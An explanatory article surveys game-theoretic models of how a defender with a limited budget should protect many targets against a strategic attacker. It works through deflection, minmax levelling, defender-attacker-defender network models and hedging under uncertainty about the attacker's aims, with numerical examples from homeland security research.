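# Game-theoretic models of defending many targets against a strategic attacker

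## The parts of an attacker–defender model

An attacker–defender model is a mathematical description of a contest between a defender, who has limited means and many things to protect, and an attacker, who weighs the defences before choosing where to strike. It uses game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Mathematicians worked on a military version of the problem from the 1920s onwards. Most current models date from after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when economists, political scientists and operations researchers (specialists in the mathematics of planning) turned to protecting the United States against terrorism. In these models, a target is anything the attacker may strike and the defender wants to protect, such as a site, a computer system, a firm or a network.

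### Which bridges, which ports?

These researchers started with the practical problem of a government that had to decide which of its many thousands of bridges, ports, power stations and cities should get guards and barriers. In *The Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructures and Key Assets*, President George W. Bush (2003) acknowledged that nobody could protect everything at all times, and expected terrorists to shift to less protected targets as security increased around the obvious ones.

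The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Office of Inspector General's *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) describes the new department's attempt to list the targets. In the summer of 2003, officials identified 160 nationally critical assets based on the deaths or economic damage an attack could cause. Congress pressed for a ranked list, and later that year their list had grown to 1,849. States and territories then submitted tens of thousands more. Officials removed duplicates but kept everything else, and by January 2006 the database held 77,069 entries, including 217 railroad bridges, 1,305 casinos, 163 water parks and 127 petrol stations, with no indication of which mattered most. CBS News reported that Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than twice as many as California.

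The press and members of Congress criticized the database for including petting zoos, but the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* noted that many critics mistook the database, which was an inventory, for a list of priorities. To set priorities, a planner also needs to know what each target is worth, how much safer spending would make it, and how the attacker will respond to that spending.

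### Value, hardening and expected loss

Much of the notation comes from *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005). If an attack on target *i* succeeds, the defender loses dᵢ and the attacker gains aᵢ. If it fails, both amounts are zero.

The attacker and defender may value the same target differently. An attacker may care about publicity as well as damage, and Bier suggests that the Statue of Liberty or the castle at Disneyland could attract terrorists out of proportion to the lives and money at stake there. Some earlier modellers assumed that both sides value every target alike, which makes the problem a zero-sum game, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

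Hardening, written xᵢ, is spending on target *i* that lowers the success probability, pᵢ(xᵢ), which is the chance that an attack on the target succeeds. Bier assumes that this probability falls as hardening rises, that each further dollar lowers it by less, and that no finite sum brings it to zero. A simple curve with these properties is p = 1/(1 + x), with x in millions of dollars. With this curve, an attack on an unprotected target always succeeds. The first million cuts the success probability to 50 per cent, the second to 33 and the third to 25, so the third million lowers it about half as much as the second.

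Such diminishing returns are a convenient assumption but do not always hold. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, point out that some defences do little until spending passes a minimum. A half-built fence, for example, gives little protection.

When the attacker also chooses how much effort to put in, the success probability depends on both sides' efforts. A contest success function is a formula that turns those efforts into chances of winning. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) describes the two most common forms. Under the auction form, whoever commits more to a target wins it for certain. Under the lottery form, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort, so an attacker who puts effort y into a target with hardening x succeeds with probability y/(x + y). When y is fixed at 1, the lottery form gives the curve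 from the earlier example, p = 1/(1 + x).

If an attack on target *i* comes, the expected loss is pᵢdᵢ, the damage multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Let qᵢ stand for the probability that the attack falls on target *i*. The expected loss over all n targets is then

L = q₁p₁(x₁)d₁ + q₂p₂(x₂)d₂ + … + qₙpₙ(xₙ)dₙ.

The defender's problem comes in two versions. An agency with a fixed budget C minimises L while keeping total spending on hardening within C. A legislature still deciding how much to spend minimises L plus the total spent on hardening, so it may spend much less than it could afford.

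If the probabilities qᵢ never change, the fixed-budget agency should spread its money until the last dollar cuts expected loss by the same amount at every target that receives any. The legislature should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Both may rightly leave some targets undefended, because even the first dollar there would do more good elsewhere. This is ordinary cost–benefit analysis, and it works for storms because their probabilities don't depend on how the targets are defended.

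### A flood and an attacker

In a simple example, a port is worth $100 million and a refinery $80 million to both attacker and defender, and each site starts with $1 million of hardening. If a flood or an attacker reaches a site with x million dollars of hardening, the chance that it gets through is p = 1/(1 + x). The flood reaches each site with a probability of 10 per cent a year regardless of hardening, whereas a single attacker inspects both sites and strikes the one with the larger expected gain, aᵢpᵢ, where aᵢ is the site's value to the attacker.

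| Hardening of the port ($m) | Value × success probability, port ($m) | Value × success probability, refinery ($m) | Expected yearly flood loss, both sites ($m) | Attacker's choice and expected loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 9.0 | port, 50 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 40 | 7.3 | refinery, 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 6.5 | refinery, 40 |

If the threat is a flood, each extra million spent on the port lowers the port's expected loss and leaves the refinery's at $4 million a year. An attacker, however, responds to the first extra million by switching from the port to the refinery, which would otherwise not have been attacked. The loss from an attack therefore falls by $10 million, from $50 million to $40 million. A planner who treated the attacker like a flood would expect it to fall by $16.7 million, to $33.3 million. The next million spent on the port saves nothing, because the attacker has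 already switched to the refinery.

This shift of an attack from a hardened target to another is called deflection, and it can leave the defender worse off. Suppose losing the refinery would cost the defender $150 million, although the attacker still values it at 80. Hardening the port then raises the defender's expected loss from $50 million to $75 million. Bier concludes more generally that a target can be too secure, and that a defender who cannot improve a badly protected target may do better to throw money away than to spend it on one that is already safe.

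The sudden jump in the table depends on the defender knowing exactly what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who has to guess. For that defender, the probability of attack moves gradually from one target to the other.

The example also assumes that the attacker always strikes somewhere. But an attacker may have other uses for people and money, or may fear capture. The attacker's opportunity cost, written K, measures what an attack gives up or puts at risk. If K were $45 million, the first extra million spent on the port would end the threat, because neither site would then be worth attacking. An attacker may also strike more than one target. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) observe in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* that much of the literature fixes the number of attacks in advance, usually at one. They let the attacker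 decide how many to launch.

Even with a single target, an attacker differs from a flood because an attacker can respond to hardening by trying harder. Zhuang and Bier give an example in which the probability of damage is y/[10(y + x + c)], where y is the attacker's effort, x is the defender's hardening and c is the target's initial security. Suppose c is 1, the attacker gains 100 from success, and each unit of effort costs 1. With no hardening, the attacker's best effort is about 2.2 units. Hardening of 1.5 units raises this to 2.5. Beyond that point effort declines, and at 9 units of hardening the attacker gives up. The probability of damage falls throughout, but more slowly at first than it would if effort stayed the same. Hardening of 1.5 units reduces it from 6.8 per cent to 5.0 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent if effort had not changed.

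### Who moves first, and who knows what

The attacker in the table could see how much the defender had spent at each site. That makes it a sequential game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defences before choosing. Walls, gates and other costly capital works fit this description well because they take time to build and are hard to conceal. In a simultaneous game, the attacker chooses without seeing the defences. The defender may still act months earlier, as long as neither side knows the other's decision when making its own.

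Solving either game means finding an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In a sequential game, modellers also require that the attacker would choose its best response to every allocation the defender might have made, including those the defender rejects. This is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and modellers find it by working backwards. The defender works out where the attacker would strike under each possible allocation, then picks the allocation for which that strike does the least harm. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proved that this reasoning leads to the minmax allocation, which minimizes the attacker's payoff from its best available strike.

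Moving first helps the defender in Zhuang and Bier's model. In the sequential game, the defender can always choose its equilibrium allocation from the simultaneous game. If the attacker has only one best reply to that allocation, the attacker will respond as before, so the defender does no worse. The defender would choose a different allocation only if it did at least as well.

A model also needs assumptions about what each side knows. Zhuang and Bier assume that both sides know the targets' values, the success probabilities and each other's aims, and acknowledge this as a limitation. Bier assumes that the attacker sees the defences perfectly and knows the defender's losses, while the defender is uncertain about what the attacker values. Bier also assumes that the defences do not change the attacker's values, which excludes hackers who prefer the most secure system because they want the challenge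 of breaking it.

### From Colonel Blotto to homeland security

These models descend from a simultaneous game that the French mathematician Émile Borel published in 1921. Two players each divide a fixed stock of soldiers among several battlefields without seeing the other's plan. Whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many battlefields as possible. Unused soldiers are worth nothing, so neither player has a reason to hold any back. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, Gross and Wagner (1950) studied a version at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which Colonel Blotto and an enemy fight over hills of different values. Borel's game has been called the Colonel Blotto game ever since.

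The game is hard to play well because any plan the enemy can foresee can be beaten. If each side has six soldiers to divide among three battlefields, an even split of 2, 2 and 2 loses two fields to 3, 3 and 0. That plan loses two fields to 4, 0 and 2, which loses two to 0, 3 and 3. A player therefore has to use a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with set probabilities. Game theorists worked for decades to find the right probabilities.

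Homeland security researchers kept the Blotto game's division of scarce resources among many places but changed many of its other assumptions. Powell argued that a state facing terrorists usually commits at least part of its resources before the attacker decides where to strike, and the resulting sequential game has a much simpler solution than most Blotto games. The new models also let the attacker and defender value targets differently, and spending more on a target improved the chance of holding it but did not guarantee success.

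*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) sets out four forms of the defender's problem. In the simplest, the sites are independent, so money spent on one does not protect the others. The second adds overarching protection, such as border control and intelligence, which covers every site at once if it works. The third combines deliberate and natural threats, as when a public health service must prepare for both bioterrorism and ordinary epidemics. In the fourth, the defender does not know which targets the terrorists prefer.

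*Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2025) continues the line of work that Borel began. It analyses a game designed with security in mind, in which only the defender has soldiers to distribute and the two sides then play a smaller game on each battlefield.

A player's score in Blotto is the number of battlefields won, which suits a war over hills better than the defence of a power grid or computer network, where the parts depend on one another. Three other rules relate the protection of the parts to the security of the whole. Under the weakest-link rule, the whole is as secure as its least protected part, as with a dike around a low-lying town. Under the best-shot rule, it is as secure as its best protected part, or as the largest single effort makes it, as when one surviving backup is enough to restore a lost file. Under the summation rule, its security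 depends on the total of all efforts, as when neighbours share the hours of a night watch.

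## Allocation when the attacker sees the defences first

Powell proved that a defender whose defences the attacker will see before striking should choose the minmax allocation. The sequential game always has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and the defender chooses this allocation in every equilibrium. It remains the right choice even when the two sides value the targets differently, so that their interests are not exactly opposed. If several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the attacker hits the one that harms the defender least.

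### Levelling the targets

Suppose an attacker values an airport at 100, a stadium at 60 and a museum at 20. An attack on a target with x units of hardening succeeds with probability p = e^(−x), so one unit cuts the probability from 100 per cent to 37 per cent. The defender has one unit to divide among the three targets. With no hardening, the attacker would strike the airport and gain 100.

The defender can find the minmax allocation by levelling. The defender first spends on the airport alone, until the attacker's expected gain there falls to 60, the same as at the stadium. This takes ln(100/60) = 0.511 units. Spending more on the airport alone would send the attacker to the stadium, so the defender divides the remaining 0.489 units between the two. The split is even because, with this curve, equal sums lower both expected gains in the same proportion. The airport receives 0.755 units in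 total, the stadium 0.245 and the museum nothing. The attacker can expect 47 from either the airport or the stadium.

No other use of the budget brings the attacker's best strike below 47. To make the airport any safer, the defender would have to take money from the stadium, which would then offer more than 47. Two common rules of thumb do worse:

| Rule | Hardening (airport, stadium, museum) | Attacker's expected gain (airport, stadium, museum) | Best strike |
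|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 0.755, 0.245, 0 | 47, 47, 20 | 47 |
| In proportion to value | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 57, 43, 18 | 57 |
| Equal shares | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 72, 43, 14 | 72 |

If the defender values each target as much as the attacker does, the last column also shows the defender's expected loss. Spending in proportion to value gives the stadium and the museum more than they need and leaves too little for the airport.

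With this curve there is a formula for the result. If the defender hardens the k most attractive targets and has a budget C, levelling brings the attacker's expected gain at each of them down to

(a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ)^(1/k) × e^(−C/k).

For the airport and the stadium, this is √6,000 × e^(−0.5), or 47. The museum gets nothing until the budget passes 2.71 units, when the expected losses at the airport and the stadium have both fallen to 20. Before then, every dollar spent on the museum raises the expected loss, because it protects a target the attacker would have skipped anyway. If the attacker's opportunity cost K were 45, a budget of 1.09 units would make every strike unprofitable, and the museum would need no protection.

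The same procedure works whenever more money steadily lowers the attack's probability of success, although the shares are harder to calculate. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derived explicit formulas for a related game with any number of assets, in which the defender commits to a probability of protecting each one. All of these calculations need the attacker's values, so a defender who has to guess them cannot level as exactly.

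### Why ties go the defender's way

Levelling uses only the attacker's values, even when the defender's losses differ from them. The port and refinery from the earlier example show why this is correct. When the refinery was worth $80 million to the attacker but $150 million to the defender, putting an extra million into the port raised the defender's expected loss to $75 million.

Levelling instead splits the extra million, giving about $778,000 to the port and $222,000 to the refinery. The attacker then expects to gain $36 million from attacking either site. The defender expects to lose $36 million if the port is attacked and $67.5 million if the refinery is.

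The defender would prefer an attack on the port, which requires the port to offer the attacker at least as much as the refinery does. Within that limit, the defender wants to protect the port as much as possible, and the most protection the port can receive is its share under levelling. The same reasoning leads a defender who would rather lose the refinery to the same allocation. The defender's losses therefore determine only which of the tied targets the defender hopes the attacker will choose.

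In Powell's equilibrium, the attacker is indifferent between the port and the refinery but chooses the port, which the defender prefers. This does not require any goodwill from the attacker, because the defender can break the tie by moving a little money from the port to the refinery. Moving $10,000 makes the port worth $36.13 million to the attacker and the refinery $35.84 million, so the attacker strictly prefers the port. The shift leaves the defender only slightly worse off, and moving $1,000 would have the same effect with an even smaller loss. If the attacker hit the refinery in an exact tie, the defender would always want to make the shift smaller but never zero, so no allocation would be best and the game would have no equilibrium. The defender's payoff under the favourable tie-break is the limit of what it can achieve with ever smaller shifts.

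How the attacker breaks ties matters in practice because ties are common. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) points out that a defender who wastes no resources will usually leave several targets equally attractive. It also shows that the defender cannot always break a tie by slightly lowering protection at the desired target, which is the usual justification for assuming that ties go the defender's way. Air marshals cover linked flights and patrol boats follow set routes, so a planner may be unable to lower protection at one target without also lowering it at another. In the paper's example with four targets and a single patrol, the standard solution gives the defender an expected loss of 1/3 if the attacker chooses the desired target. No small change to the schedule makes the attacker prefer that target, and small changes can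 only bring the loss close to 2/3. A quite different schedule brings it close to 1/2.

Money is easier to divide than patrols, but an attacker can still make mistakes. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in games with finitely many options and randomly drawn payoffs, whenever the first mover's best commitment involves randomising, the second mover almost surely has another equally good reply that leaves the first mover worse off. The paper warns that a slightly imperfect response can then do a lot of damage. Powell's defender divides a budget and does not randomise, so the theorem does not apply directly, but the port has the same weakness. After a shift of $10,000, an attacker who misjudges the difference between the two sites by $0.3 million may hit the refinery. A shift of $100,000 would widen the gap to $2.9 million but add about $1.3 million to the expected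 loss from an attack on the port, which a cautious defender might well accept.

If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, moving first never hurts the defender. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves this without Zhuang and Bier's condition that the attacker has only one best reply. The tie-break assumption requires a single defender. With two defenders, each may expect an indifferent attacker to hit the other, and *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) shows that they cannot both be right.

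### Chance and strategy in one budget

Governments must also protect the same places against storms and accidents, and the best allocation against these chance events can be very different from the best one against an attacker. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the two problems for defences whose effect is linear, so that each dollar does as much good as the last. They found that the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the attacker is strategic. Neither solution matches the common practice of proportional allocation.

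The airport, stadium and museum illustrate the difference. Suppose that the success probability is now 1 − x, so one unit of hardening makes a site completely safe, and that both sides value the sites alike. If an accident is equally likely at each site, the defender should put the whole unit into the airport. The expected loss from an accident is then 26.7, but an attacker would go to the stadium and take 60. Levelling puts 0.625 units into the airport and 0.375 into the stadium. That cuts the loss from an attack to 37.5 and raises the expected loss from an accident to 31.7. (With the exponential curve used earlier, the two allocations happen to coincide, because the amount that the next dollar saves at each site is proportional to the loss that remains there.)

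American officials often treated terrorism as a matter of chance. The Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for accidents and equipment failures. In the simplest version, analysts multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence to get the expected loss qᵢpᵢdᵢ, with the probability of attack fixed in advance. Brown and Cox (2011) object in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists research their options before deciding what to do, so a probability set beforehand cannot describe their choices. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) add in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* that even correct risk scores would not tell an agency how to spend its money. They argue that working down a ranked list until the budget runs out is unlikely to give the best result.

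### When the attacker chooses how hard to try

The attacker in Powell's game decides only where to strike. In Zhuang and Bier's game, the attacker also decides how much effort to make, and the defender uses the same budget to protect against attacks and natural disasters.

Take their single-target example again, with the same numbers as before, and suppose that damage would cost the defender 300. If the attacker always makes its best effort, hardening of x leaves a probability of damage of

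0.1 × [1 − √((1 + x)/10)].

The attacker gives up once the defender spends 9 on hardening. Each unit up to that point saves the defender more than it costs, so a defender who moves first should spend 9.

That outcome is not an equilibrium if the attacker cannot see the defences. If the attacker made no effort, the defender would save money by leaving the target unprotected, and the attacker would then start trying again. In equilibrium, hardening is 4.6 and effort is 1.9. The probability of damage is then 2.5 per cent, and the defender's total cost, including both hardening and expected damage, is 12.1 instead of 9. Zhuang and Bier prove more generally that no equilibrium of a simultaneous game combines positive hardening with zero effort by the attacker. Visible defences can deter an attack completely, though for some targets this costs the defender more than it is worth.

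When one budget covers protection against both terrorism and natural disasters, and both receive money, the last dollar spent on each should prevent the same expected loss. A planner who overlooks the attacker's extra effort may spend too much on guards and too little on flood protection.

Adding a target can also change how the defender should protect an existing one. Zhuang and Bier give an example with two sites, such as a town and a capital. If the town is damaged, the attacker gains 100 and the defender loses 200. If the capital is damaged, the attacker gains 3,000 and the defender loses 150. Both sides choose at the same time, and the cost of spending rises with the square of the total. If the town were the only site, the defender would spend one unit protecting it from attack and nothing on disasters. With the capital added, the attacker ignores the town, so the defender spends 0.5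 units protecting the capital from attack and 0.4 protecting the town from disasters.

Zhuang and Bier infer that the Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters may have been misplaced. They base this on a theoretical argument and invented numbers, and they say the model offers qualitative insights. They exempt overarching protection, such as intelligence and border security, from this conclusion.

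An attacker who can choose how much effort to make can also divide it among targets. Zhuang and Bier show that a risk-seeking attacker may strike two targets together when neither would be worth attacking alone, and they suggest this may help explain why the September 11 terrorists chose four targets. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) gives both sides fixed budgets to spread over many targets. As in levelling, a defender with a small budget should spend a larger share of it on the most valuable target. An attacker with a larger budget spreads it over more targets. A defender who prepares for a single attack when several may come has higher expected losses.

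### When the defender can react

In all of these models, the damage is settled once the attack succeeds or fails. Real systems can often adapt. If a bridge falls, drivers take another route, and the harm depends on how good that route is. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, built models of such systems at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, with the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Border Patrol at Yuma in Arizona and an electricity transmission network as examples. Their fullest version is the defender-attacker-defender model, which has three stages. The defender chooses which parts to protect, the attacker sees this and chooses which parts to destroy, and the defender then runs what is left as well as possible. In symbols, the defender looks for

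min over defences [ max over attacks [ min over operating plans (cost) ] ].

The cost can be money, lives or travel time. *Operational Models of Infrastructure Resilience* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2015) similarly ties its definition of resilience to how an operator can run the whole system after a disruption.

Alderson and colleagues' 2011 paper works through a small example using the seven bridges of Königsberg, labelled *a* to *g*. The city has 7,600 travellers, who need 37.6 minutes on average to cross it on a normal morning. The worst attack on one bridge destroys *c* and adds 9.2 minutes. Losing *d* alone would add 8.3 minutes, but losing both adds 44.5, because each is the detour for the other. Destroying two bridges at random would add only 18.9 minutes on average.

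Levelling cannot handle this. It needs a fixed value for each target, and here the value of a bridge depends on which others are still standing. Traffic is a poor substitute, since the busiest bridge, *d*, ranks only third in the disruption that its loss would cause. The best defences also follow no simple order:

| Bridges the defender can protect | Best choice against two attacks | Average journey (minutes) | Best choice against three attacks | Average journey (minutes) |
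|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | 75.9 | any | city cut in two |
| 2 | *b, d* | 65.3 | *c, f* | 103.4 |
| 3 | *b, c, d* | 58.9 | *b, d, g* | 70.5 |
| 4 | *b, c, f, g* | 55.0 | *b, d, f, g* | 59.2 |

Under levelling, a larger budget never reduces any target's protection. In Königsberg, however, planners who expect two attacks should protect bridge *c* if they can afford to protect only one bridge, but *b* and *d* if they can afford two. Repeatedly adding the single most useful defence can therefore produce the wrong set. The best choice also depends on how many attacks the planners expect. If they can afford to protect two bridges, the best pair against two attacks shares no bridge with the best pair against three.

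Building something new may help more than protecting what exists. If one indestructible bridge is added and one old bridge is protected, the average journey under the worst pair of attacks takes 53.5 minutes, slightly better than if four old bridges are protected. Alderson and colleagues do not compare the costs.

They also assume that the attacker wants only to do as much damage as possible. This is a stronger assumption than Powell's, under which the two sides can value targets differently. They justify it on practical grounds, because any other aim would have to come from experts' beliefs about the attacker, which nobody could validate.

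### Solving the three-stage problem

The last stage is the easiest. For a given defence and a given attack, a standard traffic model finds the routes that minimise total travel time. For a given defence, a second calculation searches for the attack that makes this minimum as large as possible. Choosing the defence is harder, because every defence has its own worst attack. Alderson and colleagues avoid examining all of them by building up a list of dangerous attacks:

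1. Start with no defences and find the worst attack. The travel time that results is an upper bound on the answer, because the defender can do at least this well.
2. Add the attack to the list, and find the defence that does best against the listed attacks alone. The travel time that results is a lower bound, because the real attacker has more options than the list contains.
3. Find the worst attack against the new defence. If it does less damage than any previous worst attack, lower the upper bound.
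4. Repeat the second and third steps until the two bounds are within 1 per cent of each other.

The list also reduces the three-stage problem to an ordinary two-stage one. The defender knows which attacks are on the list, so they can draw up a traffic plan for each as part of choosing the defence.

For Königsberg, this method needed 3 to 12 searches for a worst attack in each case, compared with 7 to 35 for checking every defence. All the results in the table took less than 20 minutes on a laptop.

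Larger systems are much harder to solve because the number of possible attacks and defences grows rapidly. An attacker who can destroy five of 100 bridges has about 75 million ways to do it, and a defender who can protect five has just as many choices. Each bridge is either protected or not, so the defender cannot approach the answer by moving a little money at a time, as in levelling. An approximate search for the worst attack is a possible shortcut, but it can return an attack that is already on the list, and the procedure may then loop. Alderson and colleagues prevent this by forbidding repeats.

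*Best Response Intersection* describes a newer algorithm for a defender who can protect k targets and an attacker who can strike z. It needs at most (k + z)!/(k! z!) searches for a worst attack, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. When k and z are both 5, the limit is 252 searches, whether the system has 100 parts or 10,000. Each search still requires solving the attacker's problem for the whole system, which gets harder as the system grows.

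## Allocation when the attacker's aims are unknown

Levelling works only if the defender knows what each target is worth to the attacker, and governments rarely do. Bier gives smallpox as an example. Nobody would want the United States to spend its whole security budget on preventing a smallpox attack, however terrible it would be, because terrorists may have no access to the virus or may fear that it would spread to their own communities.

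Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson modelled this uncertainty in a game with two targets. The attacker knows the values it places on them, a₁ and a₂, while the defender has only a probability distribution over those values. The distribution may favour values close to the defender's own losses, d₁ and d₂, but must give other values some probability. As before, the defender's spending sets the success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the attacker sees both before striking. Neither side randomises, and the attack looks random to the defender only because it cannot see the attacker's values.

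### Where the attack will probably fall

The attacker strikes target 1 when a₁p₁ is greater than a₂p₂, which is the same as

a₁/a₂ > p₂/p₁.

The defender estimates the chance of an attack on target 1 as the probability that this inequality holds. The estimate therefore depends on the ratio of the two success probabilities, not on their size. Halving both makes an attack half as likely to succeed but doesn't change the estimated chance that target 1 is attacked.

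Suppose the defender has no idea what the attacker wants and treats every value from 0 to 100 as equally likely for each target. If target 1 is at least as well protected as target 2, the chance of an attack on it is

q₁ = p₁/(2p₂).

For a given a₁, the attacker prefers target 1 if a₂ is below a₁p₁/p₂, which has probability a₁p₁/(100p₂). Since a₁ averages 50, the overall probability is p₁/(2p₂). This is one half if the targets are equally protected and one quarter if target 1 is twice as safe.

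A target's average value to the attacker can be a poor guide to how likely it is to be attacked. Suppose target 1 has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the attacker and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 200, while target 2 is worth 20. Target 1 has the higher average, 29, but if the two are equally protected, the attacker will choose target 2 nine times out of ten. Bier notes that, for the same reason, learning more about the attacker's interest in a target may justify either more or less protection there.

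### How a target can be too secure

A defender might have two railway stations, where losing either would cost it $100 million. The south station has open entrances that cannot be improved, so an attack there has an 80 per cent chance of success. The defender can harden the north station but has no idea which station the attacker prefers.

| Success probability, north (%) | Chance of an attack on north (%) | Expected loss at north ($m) | Expected loss at south ($m) | Total ($m) |
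|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 60 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 50 | 72.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 75 | 75.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Hardening the north station lowers the expected loss until an attack there has a 40 per cent chance of success, and raises it after that. Making the station perfectly safe would be no better than leaving it as exposed as the south station. If the chance of success is p = 1/(1 + x), where x is spending in millions of dollars, a defender who had spent $9 million on the north station would have reduced that chance to 10 per cent. Removing $7.5 million worth of protection would then lower the expected loss by $5.6 million, even if none of the money were recovered.

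The algebra gives the same answer. Putting q₁ into the formula for expected loss gives

L = p₁²d₁/(2p₂) − p₁d₂/2 + p₂d₂,

which is lowest at p₁ = p₂d₂/(2d₁), or 0.4 in this case. (The formula applies as long as target 1 is at least as safe as target 2.) When p₁ is close to zero, the first term is tiny, because an attack on target 1 would be both unlikely and unlikely to succeed. A slightly higher p₁ therefore costs almost nothing there, while every attack it draws away spares target 2 a probable loss.

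Bier finds that any target, however important, can be overprotected, even when protection is inexpensive. Bier also suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks may be a sign that a defence is working.

### Leaving a target undefended

Now suppose that the defender can harden both stations, that losing the south station would cost $800 million, and that an attack on a station succeeds with probability e^(−x), where x is the number of units spent there. The best plan is to spend the first 1.17 units on the south station and divide anything beyond that equally. If the budget is below 1.17 units, the north station gets nothing, because spending there would save little if that station were attacked and would make an attack on the south station more likely.

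Protecting a target can increase the defender's expected loss even if the protection is free. If an attack on the south station had a fixed 50 per cent chance of success, the defender's expected loss would be lowest, at $175 million, with the north station completely unprotected. Reducing an attack's chance of success at the north station to 50 per cent as well would raise the expected loss to $225 million.

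Bier thought that American policy did not follow this logic. Congress had guaranteed each state 0.75 per cent of the money for state preparedness grants, so about 40 per cent of the total was shared equally, regardless of states' size or risk. A programme meant for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

All of this assumes that the attacker can strike only once. An attacker who could hit both stations would attack the south station whatever the defender did at the north one, so protecting the north station would never be harmful. Diminishing returns to hardening help ensure that the game has a single equilibrium, in which neither side randomises. If protection comes in indivisible units, such as air marshals, the defender may do better by randomising.

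The assumption that no finite sum buys perfect safety also matters, because a defender who could afford to make both stations perfectly safe would not need to worry about deflection. The assumption that the attacker's values are fixed matters because hardening a target might attract terrorists who want the publicity of breaching somewhere like the Pentagon. The ratio rule also requires that the attacker always strike somewhere, because an attacker with an opportunity cost may not attack at all if both success probabilities fall.

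### Hedging across ten cities

Uncertainty about the attacker also gives the defender a reason to hedge by protecting targets that are probably not the attacker's first choice. If the defender of the two stations knew that the attacker valued them in the same proportion as the defender did, levelling would leave the north station unprotected until the budget passed 2.08 units. A defender with no idea of the attacker's values would start protecting it at 1.17 units. Bier, Bonorato and Wang (2013), in *Achieving Realistic Levels of Defensive Hedging*, expect real decision makers to insist on some hedging when they cannot tell which targets terrorists prefer.

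In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) studied the ten American urban areas with the highest expected losses from terrorism. They assumed that a terrorist scores each city on several attributes, such as population and expected property loss, and takes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights the defender does not know. They also included an unobserved attribute to represent anything that matters to the terrorist but that the defender has not thought of. Each city's score on this attribute is a random number between 0 and 1.

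The defender hedges because of the unobserved attribute. Any city might score highly on it, so even an unlikely target could be the terrorist's favourite. Wang and Bier's earlier *Target-Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility* (2011) shows that every target has a positive chance of attack when the defender is uncertain enough.

Wang and Bier estimated the weights by probabilistic inversion. An expert ranks the most and least attractive cities, and a computer searches for a distribution of weights that would reproduce that ranking. Intelligence analysts often dislike giving numerical probabilities, and with this method they only have to rank cities. The two experts in this study were hypothetical, so the results show how the method behaves but not which cities need money.

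Six of the ten cities show why the choice of attributes mattered:

| Urban area | Expected property loss ($m) | Population (millions) | Yearly air departures | Daily traffic on busiest bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 413 | 9.3 | 23,599 | 596,400 |
| Chicago | 115 | 8.3 | 39,949 | 318,800 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 1.7 | 19,142 | 277,700 |
| Washington, DC | 36 | 4.9 | 17,253 | 254,975 |
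| Philadelphia | 21 | 5.1 | 13,640 | 192,204 |
| Houston | 11 | 4.2 | 20,979 | 308,060 |

The first expert ranked New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington as the top five, with Houston last. Using only property loss and population, the procedure gave the unobserved attribute 31 per cent of the weight. It also gave Washington more money than San Francisco, although both the expert's ranking and the expected property losses put San Francisco higher. Adding air departures and bridge traffic cut the unobserved attribute's weight to 24 per cent and moved San Francisco ahead of Washington.

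The change was larger for the second expert, who ranked Chicago first, Houston fourth and Philadelphia last. When the model used only property loss and population, the unobserved attribute took 40 per cent of the weight, and populous Philadelphia received relatively generous funding while Houston got little. Adding the transport data reduced the unobserved weight to 18 per cent, and the allocation matched the expert's ranking much better. Wang and Bier suggest using the unobserved weight as a diagnostic, since a high figure means the listed attributes do not explain the expert's judgement.

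How much a defender should hedge depends on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, contrasts two papers from 2008. Jenelius and colleagues found that uncertainty about the attacker's values had a large effect on the best allocation, while Bier and several co-authors, who assumed a different probability distribution, found little effect. Wang also reviews models with several attributes and concludes that the less a defender knows about the attacker's aims, the more the allocation should follow the defender's own values.

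### What intelligence is worth

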